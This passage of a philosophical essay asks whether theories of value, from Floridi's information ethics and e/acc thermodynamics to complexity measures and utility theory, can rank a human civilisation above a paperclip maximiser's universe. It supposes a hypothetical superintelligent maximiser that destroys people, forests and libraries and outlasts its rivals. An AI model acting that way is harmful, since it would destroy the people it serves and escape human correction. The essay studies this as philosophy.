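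This theory is appealing because it extends a view many people already accept. In environmental ethics, forests and rivers deserve respect, as do the creatures that can suffer in them. Floridi treats his ethics as a further step in the same direction. It can also explain why burning the last copy of a dull book seems wrong even if nobody would ever have read it.

He could easily condemn the maximiser, since it breaks law zero on the largest possible scale when it turns forests, libraries and people into wire. Its finished universe is a more awkward case for him, because every paperclip is an information entity with a minimal claim to respect. If a few surviving humans wanted to melt down a trillion paperclips to build a city, they would need a justification. They would surely have one, because a city adds quality and variety, but it would rest on the last of the four laws, since the first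 three only require them to leave existing things alone.

That makes the theory depend heavily on how we judge quality. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and J. W. Sanders offer a formal definition, which they call an entropy structure, and explain that it "encapsulates human value judgement" about cyberspace. This may be the only workable approach. But if human judgement decides what counts as an improvement, the theory rules out the paperclips partly because people reject them. In any case, many readers will not accept the minimal claim, since few people feel they need an excuse for bending a paperclip out of shape. In *There's something about Mary*, Kenneth Einar Himma found Floridi's arguments insufficient and thought the thesis implausible given ordinary intuitions.

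### Effective accelerationism and its physics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technology, and artificial intelligence above all, to advance as fast as possible. Its supporters claim that physics justifies this. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that life began when matter rearranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to more entropy. They treat evolution, intelligence, companies and capitalism as further forms of this process. They aim to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and have no particular loyalty to biological life.

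The two pseudonymous writers also argue that planners have crude models and poor information, while a competitive market tries many things at once and keeps what works. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in their version says that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a society which suppresses variety will adapt more slowly and eventually lose to one that doesn't. They add that if every species in our ancestry had been afraid of new evolutionary branches, we would never have existed. They describe their attitude to the process as faith, as the Palladium essay does.

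*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* traces the thermodynamic claim to the physicist Jeremy England, and in particular to *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. His starting point is a standard result about matter left undisturbed at a steady temperature. Once it has settled, the relative probability of two arrangements *j* and *k* depends only on their energies:

p(j) / p(k) = exp[−(E_j − E_k) / kT]

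Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The arrangement with less energy is more likely.

This rule fails when something outside keeps doing work on the matter, as sunlight does on a leaf. In 1999 Gavin Crooks derived a relation that still holds. It compares the probability of a particular sequence of changes with the probability of the same sequence backwards, when the outside force also runs backwards:

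P(forwards) / P(backwards) = exp[Q / kT]

*Q* is the heat the system releases into its surroundings during the forward sequence. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. A change that gives off a lot of heat is therefore hard to undo. Energy from outside pushes the system over a barrier, and once that energy has escaped as heat, it can't push the system back.

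England's hypothesis, which he calls dissipative adaptation, is that such changes accumulate. Matter under a steady drive would then tend to end up in shapes unusually good at absorbing work from that drive and dissipating it. Quanta Magazine reports that his calculations suggest groups of atoms can start to tap an outside energy source in this way, and that the tendency might encourage self-replication. In an experiment that England cites, researchers put 40 conducting beads in oil under a high voltage. The beads started in random positions and generally gathered into branching structures, which dissipated energy faster than the random arrangement had.

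England is more careful than his admirers in e/acc. He compares arrangements that have equal energy and that the system can reach equally easily, and he calls it a speculative hypothesis that driven matter has a vast and diverse set of such arrangements. His argument also does not imply that dissipation keeps rising. An arrangement may be likely because energy was absorbed in reaching it, yet no longer absorb any, as when a loud note shatters a glass. Systems close to equilibrium can even settle into the state where they produce entropy most slowly. Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016) adds that he avoids words such as "consciousness" because they are too loaded. His equations relate heat to the probabilities of microscopic changes. They do not predict that markets will outdo planners, and the "will of the universe" comes from e/acc rather than from him.

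### Why dissipation is not order

Even if the universe does favour whatever dissipates the most free energy, it does not follow that it favours order. Dissipating free energy turns it into heat that can no longer do work, which raises the total entropy. A crystal near absolute zero has very low entropy but dissipates nothing. A forest fire reduces trees to ash and releases in an afternoon the energy they took a century to store.

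Living things complicate the matter because they both maintain order and produce entropy. A cat keeps its body ordered by eating, but its heat and waste raise the entropy of its surroundings by more than enough to offset that order. Someone who valued low entropy would see this increase as a drawback of having cats, would want it kept as small as possible, and might prefer to leave the fuel in distant stars unburnt. A follower of e/acc wants civilisation to use that fuel. According to the thermodynamic part of the theory, nature favours the production of heat, and cats are a good way of producing it.

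An expanding paperclip industry would do very well by this standard, since it would use up the energy of one star after another and would not favour biological life. A humanitarian government might use just as much energy, but it might also set aside nature reserves, limit growth to what its citizens wanted, or let them take long holidays.

The maximiser doesn't aim to dissipate as much energy as possible, so someone who values dissipation would find it disappointing in some ways. It would avoid losing energy as heat, because that energy might have helped to make another paperclip, and when it had finished, its paperclips would lie inert. But nobody who is horrified by the paperclips is horrified because the maximiser dissipates too little energy.

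E/acc's supporters can reply that *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes converting free energy to entropy in one place but to "utility" in another, which sounds friendlier. Utility could mean whatever helps a civilisation maintain itself and grow, but then a steel mill on Mars has plenty of it. If it instead means what is good for people, or for other beings with lives of their own, then that good is the standard and the thermodynamics no longer matters.

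E/acc's supporters have a better reply, based on their distrust of central control. A paperclip singleton would be as centralised as a regime can be, and they would expect a more adaptable competitor to overtake it. But the maximiser could try many methods while keeping one goal, and once it had no rivals, nobody could overtake it. More importantly, the reply is only a prediction about who will win. If the maximiser won anyway, e/acc's supporters would have been wrong about the will of the universe, and by their own standard they should then accept the result. Their claim that conscious intelligences will outcompete unconscious "zombies" is also a prediction. It would be welcome news if true, but they give no evidence for it, and it matters only to someone who already thinks consciousness is better.

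### From what nature does to what is good

A reader who commented on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that the universe wills the cancer to consume her so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He may be right that her body would nourish them, but he gives no reason to want this outcome. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he complained of writers who move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

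Moore turned the complaint into a test, and his targets included evolutionary moralists such as Herbert Spencer. If "good" meant "highly evolved", nobody who understood the words could wonder whether a highly evolved thing was good. But people can sensibly wonder about this, so the words do not mean the same thing. People can also sensibly wonder whether something is good if it dissipates a lot of energy or if it is unified, so nobody can establish Nozick's theory by defining value as organic unity.

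Leibniz had an argument that what wins is good, though few people now accept it. In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, he compared possible things to weights that pull against one another and settle so as to produce the greatest total descent. Possible things similarly strain towards existence in proportion to the reality they contain. Leibniz held that perfection is an amount of reality, so the things that win are the best, and a good God chooses them for that reason. E/acc keeps the idea that things strive, but drops God and the argument that what wins is good.

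The laws of thermodynamics limit us but allow a very wide range of choices, so they don't support the defence of e/acc that resistance is futile and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A hospital, a war and a paperclip factory all raise total entropy, so all three are consistent with the second law. England's result, if it holds for civilisations at all, is only about what is probable.

Another defence is to state a value openly as a premise, for example that more intelligence in the universe is good. We can then use physics to work out how to get more of it, without deriving an ought from an is. This is valid, but the premise has to be justified without physics. The paperclip maximiser is a good test of the premise because it is the most intelligent thing in its universe. A commenter on *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)* went further, suspecting that a committed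 supporter would say entropy was always the true goal and humans rebelled against it when they came to want love, friendship and survival. If that is the choice, those human goals seem better than entropy.

The best reply to Moore is that goodness could be a natural property even though, as he argued, "good" doesn't mean the same as any term for a natural property. "Water" doesn't mean "H₂O", and people could once wonder whether water was H₂O, yet it is. Philosophers have made this objection since the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus about it. Some of Moore's defenders answer that the idea of water leaves science to discover what water is, because water is whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves. They say the idea of goodness doesn't leave anything similar to discover.

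Even if goodness could be a natural property, someone has to show which one it is. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves. Dissipation would similarly have to explain why kindness is good and torture bad, and it can't even explain why a forest is better than a forest fire. Organic unity does far better, because it accounts for much of what people admire in paintings, theories and animals. But this counts as success only because it matches judgements people already make about what is good. An advocate who relies on those judgements can't ignore the equally firm judgement that a universe of paperclips, however well organised its industry, would be a terrible waste.

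## Whether any measure of order separates paperclips from a civilisation

Nozick's theory of organic unity has no rule for putting numbers on unity or diversity, but mathematicians have precisely defined several other quantities. If one of them were high for a civilisation and low for a universe of paperclips, the goddess could care about that quantity alone and still prefer the humanitarian singleton, so Alphaceph's objection would fail.

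These quantities apply to strings of 0s and 1s, or to whatever produces the strings. This restriction excludes little, because anyone who can describe an arrangement of matter to a fixed precision can write the description as a string.

### Entropy and the shortest program

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in a source of messages. If the source produces message *x* with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

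H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible messages. This is roughly the number of fair coin tosses that someone would need, on average, to imitate the source. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

Entropy belongs to the source, so it has no direct application to a single string, or to the one universe that a maximiser leaves behind. Kolmogorov complexity does apply to single strings:

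K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) explain in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that a string drawn from a computable source usually has a Kolmogorov complexity (K) close to the source's entropy. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, since a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. No general method can compute K exactly. A compression program such as gzip gives only an upper limit, because a shorter description may exist that gzip can't find.

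Three example strings are each a million bits long. The first is a random 1,000-bit block repeated 1,000 times. The second records a million tosses of a fair coin. The third is an archive from a small library, with room for about 20,000 words of English at eight bits per character.

A program for the repeated block needs to contain the block and an instruction to print it 1,000 times, so K is a little over 1,000 bits. For the coin tosses, K is almost certainly close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The archive's K lies between these two values. Suppose a good compressor shrinks the archive to a quarter of its size, or 250,000 bits. The true K could be lower.

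If value were measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing, a record of random coin tosses would be worth more than a library of the same length. This problem came up on LessWrong in response to *Complexity based moral values*, a post in which a user called Dmytry suggested that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive notion of complexity. One reader answered that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy. Another user agreed that the way to maximise complexity would be to heat a person to the highest attainable temperature or throw them into a black hole.

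If she wants K to be as low as possible, she should choose the repeated block, and a lattice of identical paperclips is similarly repetitive. Choosing a middle value of K doesn't help either, because a string of 250,000 coin tosses followed by 750,000 zeros has about the same K as the archive, yet nobody would mind losing the string.

### How long the shortest program runs

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring how many steps the shortest program that prints a string takes to run, instead of how long the program is. He called this logical depth. His reasoning in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) starts from Occam's razor. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of the string, then the number of steps it takes is the length of the string's most plausible history.

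The running time of the single shortest program is an unreliable measure of depth, since a program one bit longer might run far faster. Bennett's full definition therefore uses two numbers. A string is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than *d* steps could be compressed by at least *s* bits. Any quick explanation of the string then contains at least *s* bits of unexplained assumptions.

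The repeated block and the coin tosses are both shallow, because near-shortest programs for them do little except print. The archive is probably deep. Suppose it includes eclipse tables and some mathematics, and a 200,000-bit program can print the whole archive by calculating these, while the 250,000-bit program stores them in compressed form and unpacks them. The fast program then contains about 50,000 bits that the slow one derives, so the archive has depth with about 50,000 bits of significance. Nobody knows how long the slow program would take. More generally, Bennett expects such things to be deep because they contain evidence of a long past, as even a single DNA molecule does. In a library, that evidence includes loanwords, copied mistakes and arguments against earlier books.

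Depth also obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is unlikely to. In his example, adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile broth hardly changes the broth's free energy but greatly increases its depth. When the bacterium's descendants fill the flask, the free energy drops sharply but the depth barely changes. A follower of e/acc, who values the conversion of free energy, would value the second event more.

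In *Universal Ethics*, Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye look for an ethical standard that any agent could apply, including a robot or an extraterrestrial. They propose that we preserve depth, increase it, and support whatever preserves and increases it. Their theory explains why it is worse to destroy the last copy of a book than one of a hundred, and why endangered species deserve special care. Since two identical books have about the same depth as one, a universe of identical paperclips would be worth about as much by their standard as a single paperclip.

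That result depends on how we add things up, which Vidal and Delahaye leave open. They list several possible goals, two of which are

maximise LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

maximise LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ)

where LD is logical depth and the Cs are the parts of the universe. The first goal measures the parts together, so copies add almost nothing. The second measures each part separately, so copies count in full. The Earth has enough mass for about 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips of one gram each. Under the second goal, ten billion people would each need 6 × 10¹⁷ times the depth of a paperclip to match them. They might well have it, but a machine that pursued this goal would do better still to pick one deep object, such as a frozen bacterium, and copy it for ever.

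### A long computation with no purpose

A fourth string causes more trouble for depth, even if we count copies only once. It is the output of a program of about 2,000 bits that starts with a short seed, flips and shuffles bits by an arbitrary rule for 10¹⁸ steps, and prints the million bits in its memory. At a billion steps a second, this takes about 32 years. Assume there is no shortcut, so any much faster program would have to contain nearly the whole string.

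| String of a million bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Steps taken by a near-shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| Block repeated 1,000 times | a little over 1,000 bits | about a million |
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 bits | about a million |
| Library archive | at most 250,000 bits (assumed) | unknown, probably very many |
| Output of the pointless computation | at most about 2,000 bits | 10¹⁸ |

The pointless output is very deep, with about 998,000 bits of significance, but worthless. It looks like the coin tosses, and nobody could learn anything from it except that a machine had been running for 32 years. If the archive turned out to be deeper, the programmer could make the output deeper still by running the machine longer. Mathematicians can't yet prove that a particular computation of this kind has no shortcut, but Bennett argues, on a standard assumption in cryptography, that efficient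 processes can produce deep objects. Strings of the kind this example needs therefore probably exist.

Vidal and Delahaye credit Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of its transactions, with great logical depth and treat it as an example of how depth and value go together. Much of the computation behind the blockchain consists of guessing numbers until one happens to pass a test. A short program could omit the winning guesses and recover them by repeating this enormous search. The guessing makes the record hard to forge, which is useful only because people want a record they can trust. The same search with no transactions attached would produce just as many hard-to-find numbers without protecting any record.

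Vidal and Delahaye seem aware of the difficulty when they turn to science. They write that the most important theories are those that required the greatest effort, and add that they mean "a well-formed and well-informed effort". But the number of steps in a computation is the same whether or not the effort was well informed, so this condition adds a standard that depth doesn't include.

### Counting only the regularities

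Another approach is to ignore the random part of a string and measure the rest. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd called this effective complexity. Ruijgrok (2026), in *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, quotes their definition: "the length of a concise description of the system's perceived regularities". A formal version, sophistication, goes back to Kolmogorov himself. It divides the description of a string *x* into two parts. One part is a program that lists a set *S* of strings, one of which is *x*. The other part picks *x* out of the set, which takes about log₂|S| bits if *S* has |S| members. Only descriptions close to the shortest possible count:

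K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

where *c* is a small allowance. The sophistication of *x* is the smallest K(S) that satisfies this condition.

For the coin tosses, *S* can be the set of all strings of a million bits. A very short program can list that set, so their sophistication is close to zero. For the repeated block, *S* can be the set of all strings that repeat some block of 1,000 bits 1,000 times, which also has a short rule. The pointless output can't have a sophistication much above 2,000 bits, because sophistication never exceeds K by more than a constant. The archive's set would contain texts that obey English spelling and grammar and describe roughly the same world, and the rules for such a set might take tens of thousands of bits. On this estimate, the archive has a far higher sophistication than the other three strings.

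The estimate is probably wrong. Aaronson and colleagues show that the output of any short program that uses randomness almost certainly has low sophistication, because *S* can be the set of outputs the program produces with about the same probability as *x*. Many physicists think that the universe had a simple beginning and obeys fairly simple laws. If so, it resembles such a program, and a description of everything in it needs few bits besides the random ones. A civilisation and the paperclips would then both have low sophistication. Aaronson had conjectured in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that sophistication would explain how complexity grows in physical systems, but he and his colleagues concluded that in its unlimited form it never becomes large for such systems.

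They suggest fixing this by allowing only programs that finish within a reasonable time. Nobody could use the laws of physics to list possible libraries within any such limit, so the rules of English would count again. But someone has to choose the limit, and what counts as a regularity then depends on who is looking for it. Ruijgrok gives the example of a graph made of a few flat steps. It is simple to the eye, which is good at finding edges, but complicated to the ear, which analyses sounds into pure tones and would need a great many of them to represent the steps. The reverse is true of a wiggly curve built from fifteen pure tones.

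Even if everyone agreed on the limits, the regularities might be worthless. A computer could make up a language with a grammar as long as that of English, and an equally long list of facts about things that don't exist. A million bits of text built from these could have the same sophistication as the archive.

Readers of *Complexity based moral values* argued over a similar case. One wrote that people want you to be happy because you enjoy a piece of fine art, not because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars you passed on the way to work is prime. Dmytry replied that the car calculation is laughably simple compared with the image recognition that enjoying art requires. But someone pointed out in another comment that a randomly chosen rule as complex as image recognition would look like an elaborate hash function, which scrambles data into a code. Such a rule would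 be complex enough, but nobody would care about it.

### Cream and coffee

The difficulty of choosing what to ignore affected the best-known attempt to track how complexity grows, which concerned cream mixing into coffee. At first the cup is easy to describe, with cream on top and coffee below, and it is easy to describe again once they have mixed. In between, the swirls and tendrils seem to need a longer description. Entropy rises throughout, but complexity seems to rise and then fall.

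Aaronson, the physicist Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette tested this on a simulated cup, a square grid in which each cell holds cream or coffee. The top half starts full of cream. In the main version, each step swaps one pair of unlike neighbouring cells. In a simpler version for comparison, each cream particle wanders independently and several can share a cell.

The researchers estimated entropy by compressing the whole grid with gzip and measuring the size of the resulting file. To estimate complexity, they blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the square around it, and sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed. They then compressed the blurred picture. Blurring removes the position of each particle but keeps the large shapes, so the compressed size is a rough, practical version of sophistication.

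In both versions entropy rose, while complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The peak grew in proportion to the width of the cup, and the time needed to reach it grew with the number of cells. But some of the measured complexity may have come from the way the cells were sorted into categories. Where the cream shades smoothly into the coffee, some row of cells lies on the border between two categories, and tiny fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other. The compressor has to record these fluctuations as if they were a pattern. With seven categories and smoothed border rows, the complexity of the simpler version almost disappeared, as a proof in the paper's appendix predicted. A smaller peak remained in the main version, and the paper takes this as evidence that the mixing fluids really did become complex.

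Within days Brent Werness, a probability theorist, found a serious error. In an update to his blog post about the paper, also called *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson reported that a 2009 theorem implies that the main version never becomes complex either. The remaining peak probably came from border flicker that the correction had missed. Aaronson took responsibility for not looking at the data more carefully. He stood by the general idea and the method of measurement, and began looking for a better model, such as a tendril of cream whose tip wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail.

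Two other studies do find a rise and fall, with different measures. *Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) followed a simulated gas as it spread from the left half of a box, and averaged 100 runs. Ruijgrok used the equation for diffusion and scored a curve by how many flat steps a good approximation of it needs:

V(f) = ¼ (∫ |f′(x)|^½ dx)²

Here *f* gives the amount of cream at each height. V begins at zero, rises quickly and returns to zero, and Ruijgrok found the same pattern by compressing a simulated cup. This doesn't contradict Werness, because a smooth slope takes many flat steps to approximate but only a short formula to write down. The rise is also small. A straight line from no cream to all cream has a V of ¼, the maximum for any curve that climbs steadily over the same range. The curve cos(100πx), which falls and rises fifty times between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, has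 a V of about 46.

The pattern in the coffee is plausible, but its size depends on what the investigator chooses to blur or count. Even intricate tendrils would be a poor guide to value, since few people would want to keep their coffee half mixed.

### The factories and the finished paperclips

Complexity may rise and then fall in the paperclip future, as in the hypothesis about coffee. While the maximiser is at work, its industry and its plans for dealing with whatever it meets may be very complex, even though its goal is simple. This complexity is separate from the amount of information in an agent's preferences, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Complexity of value*. Once the last factory has turned itself into paperclips, very little complexity is left.

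A goddess who judges the future only by its final state can therefore call the finished paperclips a failure, but she must call the humanitarian future a failure too. Physicists expect every structure in the universe to disperse eventually, in about 10¹⁰⁰ years on an estimate by Aaronson and colleagues. To tell the two futures apart, she has to count earlier states as well, including the millions of years during which the maximiser's industry was growing. Depending on how long that industry lasted and what it had to invent, it might compare well with a quiet human society that stayed on a few planets.

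Depth gives the maximiser another way to improve its score. Bennett says that a small fragment of a long-evolved system can contain evidence of the whole system's depth. If a maximiser kept one DNA sample and one memory chip with its own design on it, much of the depth of life on Earth and of the machine's own history might survive. Vidal and Delahaye could object that a living civilisation would go on adding depth, as their second duty requires, but a maximiser that kept computing and stored the results would also add depth.

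The problem goes beyond these particular measures. Suppose the maximiser makes paperclips in two shapes, one for 0 and the other for 1, and arranges them to spell out a complete description of a city over a thousand years, including every conversation. Any measure that depends only on this string of 0s and 1s gives the city and the paperclips the same score, even though nobody lives in the paperclips. Anyone who thinks the paperclips lack something the city has must say what the string describes and why it matters that the thing described actually happens.

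Even if the goddess had a formula that rejected the paperclips, it might not distinguish a cruel city from a kind one. The cruel city could have libraries, old quarrels and elaborate institutions, all serving torment, and a full description of it could be as long, deep and sophisticated as a description of the kind city.

Exact measures are still useful to people who have already decided what they care about. They refute the claim that a paperclip universe and a civilisation are equally ordered, since the finished paperclips need a far shorter description than a living society does, at any level of detail where people would notice the difference. The slow growth law is a good reason to be careful with old languages and forests, because nobody can quickly make a replacement as deep. Someone who values knowledge can use the difference between copies and new work to decide what to save first.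 Each of these uses depends on people's values. Hector Zenil, who also wants to derive an ethics from computation, holds that an artificial intelligence should adopt only a framework that humans are willing to adopt.

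## How human values differ from an arbitrary utility function

Since measures of order can't distinguish a kind city from a cruel one, the case for the humanitarian singleton has to rest on what people value. But the paperclip maximiser also has values, which are precise and consistent, and it pursues them harder than any person has ever pursued a goal. Anyone who thinks human values should determine which future is better has to explain how they differ from the machine's, apart from being ours.

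### What rationality requires

Economists and philosophers usually describe an agent's aims with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The justification is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns preferences among gambles. Write pA + (1 − p)B for a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise yields B, where A and B may themselves be gambles. The AI researcher Abram Demski lists the four axioms, which in words are:

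1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
4. Independence: it likes A at least as much as B if and only if it likes pA + (1 − p)C at least as much as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above zero.

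An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(A₁) + p₂u(A₂) + … + pₙu(Aₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes expected utility as the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any intermediate outcome and some gamble between the best and the worst. That outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in the gamble. Independence lets us substitute these gambles for the outcomes inside any larger gamble, which then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome. The agent picks the gamble with the highest such chance.

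The axioms of utility theory don't refer to people, pain or paperclips. They rule out certain combinations of preferences, such as preferring clips to staples, staples to pins and pins to clips. An agent with those preferences would pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it would have its original item and three fewer pennies. Any agent that wants money has a reason to avoid this loss, whatever it wants the money for.

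Consider three futures, in which the universe becomes paperclips, fills with flourishing people or remains dust. Two agents might rank them like this:

| | Paperclips | Flourishing | Dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Humanitarian ruler | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Maximiser, multiplied by a million | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The maximiser values flourishing slightly because flourishing people use some paperclips. The ruler ranks dust above paperclips because dust might one day form a planet with life on it.

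Suppose the maximiser and the ruler can each choose between certain flourishing and a gamble that yields paperclips with a 1 in 500 chance and dust otherwise. The maximiser values the gamble at 0.002 and flourishing at 0.001, so it gambles. The ruler values the gamble at about 0.1 and flourishing at 1, so the ruler chooses flourishing. Both agents satisfy the axioms, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

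If we multiply the maximiser's numbers by a million, the gamble is worth 2,000 and flourishing 1,000, so the maximiser still gambles. Its other choices also stay the same, because both sides of each comparison grow by the same factor. The larger numbers don't describe a stronger desire, just as measuring a road in millimetres instead of kilometres doesn't make it longer. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means we can multiply all its numbers by any positive constant and add any constant to them.

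The larger numbers also don't give the maximiser a stronger claim on the universe, though they would seem to if we settled the dispute by adding up utilities. With the original numbers, flourishing totals 1.001 and paperclips 1, so flourishing wins narrowly. After the multiplication, paperclips win by about a million to a thousand, although neither agent wants anything different. We could require everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, but that is a moral decision that doesn't follow from the theorem, and the maximiser could get round the rule by building a second maximiser.

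The axioms are even less restrictive than they appear. A program that picks A over B, B over C and C over A violates transitivity only if "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" count as the same outcome. If we treat them as different outcomes, a utility function fits the program perfectly. So the axioms rule something out only after someone has decided which differences between outcomes matter, and people make that decision using values they already have.

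### Whether a superintelligence would learn to be good

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so very intelligent agents might still come to want good things for some other reason, but they need not. The theorem suggests why, since an agent that maximises expected utility needs both estimates of what each action would lead to and utilities for the results. If we gave the maximiser the ruler's utilities and left its estimates alone, it would use the same ingenuity to make people flourish.

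Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky on the difference between an agent's beliefs and its utility function. When a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but nothing similar corrects a utility function. A paperclip maximiser that is mistaken about the melting point of steel will get fewer paperclips and find out why. If it is right about steel, it will get the paperclips it wants, and nothing about that result will lead it to want something else.

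The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, used this distinction to argue that a superintelligence might well become ethical. He began with the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is. Staples might count, and so might clips that are 20 nanometres long, would snap in use, or exist only in a simulation. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal was.

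Petersen uses coherence to explain how a machine could learn a final goal. This looks impossible because, if the machine changes its goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that it had all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. But on Petersen's account, people with a vague aim, such as happiness, work out what it involves by making their desires, their beliefs and the available means fit together. Coherence can guide them without being a further goal.

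He then argued that a coherent agent has to respect aims other than its present ones. Derek Parfit imagined a man who dreads future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Sharon Street asked how such a person, whom she named Hortense, would live. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her plans are incoherent because she treats her future self as an enemy.

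Petersen argued that a coherent machine would cooperate with its future selves. Because software can copy itself, the machine would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant working on the same project. He extended this reasoning back to the designers, who began the project and wanted paperclips that people could use. Their goals are connected to everyone else's. In his view, a machine that looked for the most coherent combination of all those goals would be reasoning ethically.

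The argument is weak where it extends cooperation from a machine's successors back to its designers. A machine has a practical reason to cooperate with its successors, because they will carry out its plans. It has no such reason to serve its designers once they can't affect it. It could know exactly what they meant and treat this only as a fact about the past. Coherence alone doesn't produce kindness either. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

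Petersen also admitted that his argument fails for simple goals. Programmers might specify a paperclip's alloy, size and shape so precisely that the machine had nothing left to learn about its goal, and Yudkowsky's molecular squiggles might need even less specification. Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. Even if they were, they would become good only by drawing on other creatures' goals.

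The British philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for anything else. He also doubts that final goals are separate from means, arguing that every final goal in nature began as a means and grew out of proportion. On his account, a powerful mind would pursue self-improvement for its own sake, and a fixation on paperclips would not last. Omohundro, by contrast, described self-improvement as a step towards other goals.

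A patient maximiser could cope with the competition Land describes by improving itself while it had rivals and making paperclips later. Checking that each improved version still had the goal of making paperclips would put it at a disadvantage, and it might lose the race as a result. But if it won, no competitor would remain to take advantage of its return to making paperclips. Land's point about means is fair as history, and it explains how new final goals can arise. But it doesn't single out intelligence, because creatures have come to love food, status and their children in the same way as knowledge.

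Even if Land is right, the humanitarian singleton gains nothing, because the winner would turn the stars into computers instead of paperclips and would have no more use for people than the maximiser has.

### Number, inconsistency, reflection and experience

If intelligence doesn't favour human values, perhaps their structure sets them apart. People want thousands of things, while the maximiser wants one. But suppose that somebody draws a hundred goals at random for a machine, such as paperclips, seven-sided crystals and lead spheres, and that its utility is

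u = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₁₀₀n₁₀₀

where each n is the number of objects of one kind and each w is the weight the machine gives that kind. The machine will put all its matter into whichever kind yields the most utility per gram, so its hundred goals lead to a universe full of one thing. To get variety, each extra object of a kind must add less than the one before. If we replace each n with its logarithm, the machine will divide its matter among the hundred kinds in proportion to their weights.

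An arbitrary utility function with diminishing returns might fill the future with a hundred kinds of object, such as paperclips and lead spheres, instead of one. Someone who thought the paperclips pointless would think the same of the other objects. Human wants also tend to have diminishing returns, which is one reason a human future would probably be varied, but that variety is attractive because of what people want.

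People are also inconsistent, sometimes in ways that break the axioms. Many would rather have a million dollars for certain than a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so the independence axiom requires them to choose the same way both times. Because they don't, no utility function over amounts of money strictly fits their choices.

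Human values are inconsistent, unlike the maximiser's, but this is hardly a merit. An agent that prefers clips to staples, staples to pins and pins to clips is also inconsistent, and is no better for it. Inconsistency is useful to people mainly because noticing it makes them reconsider.

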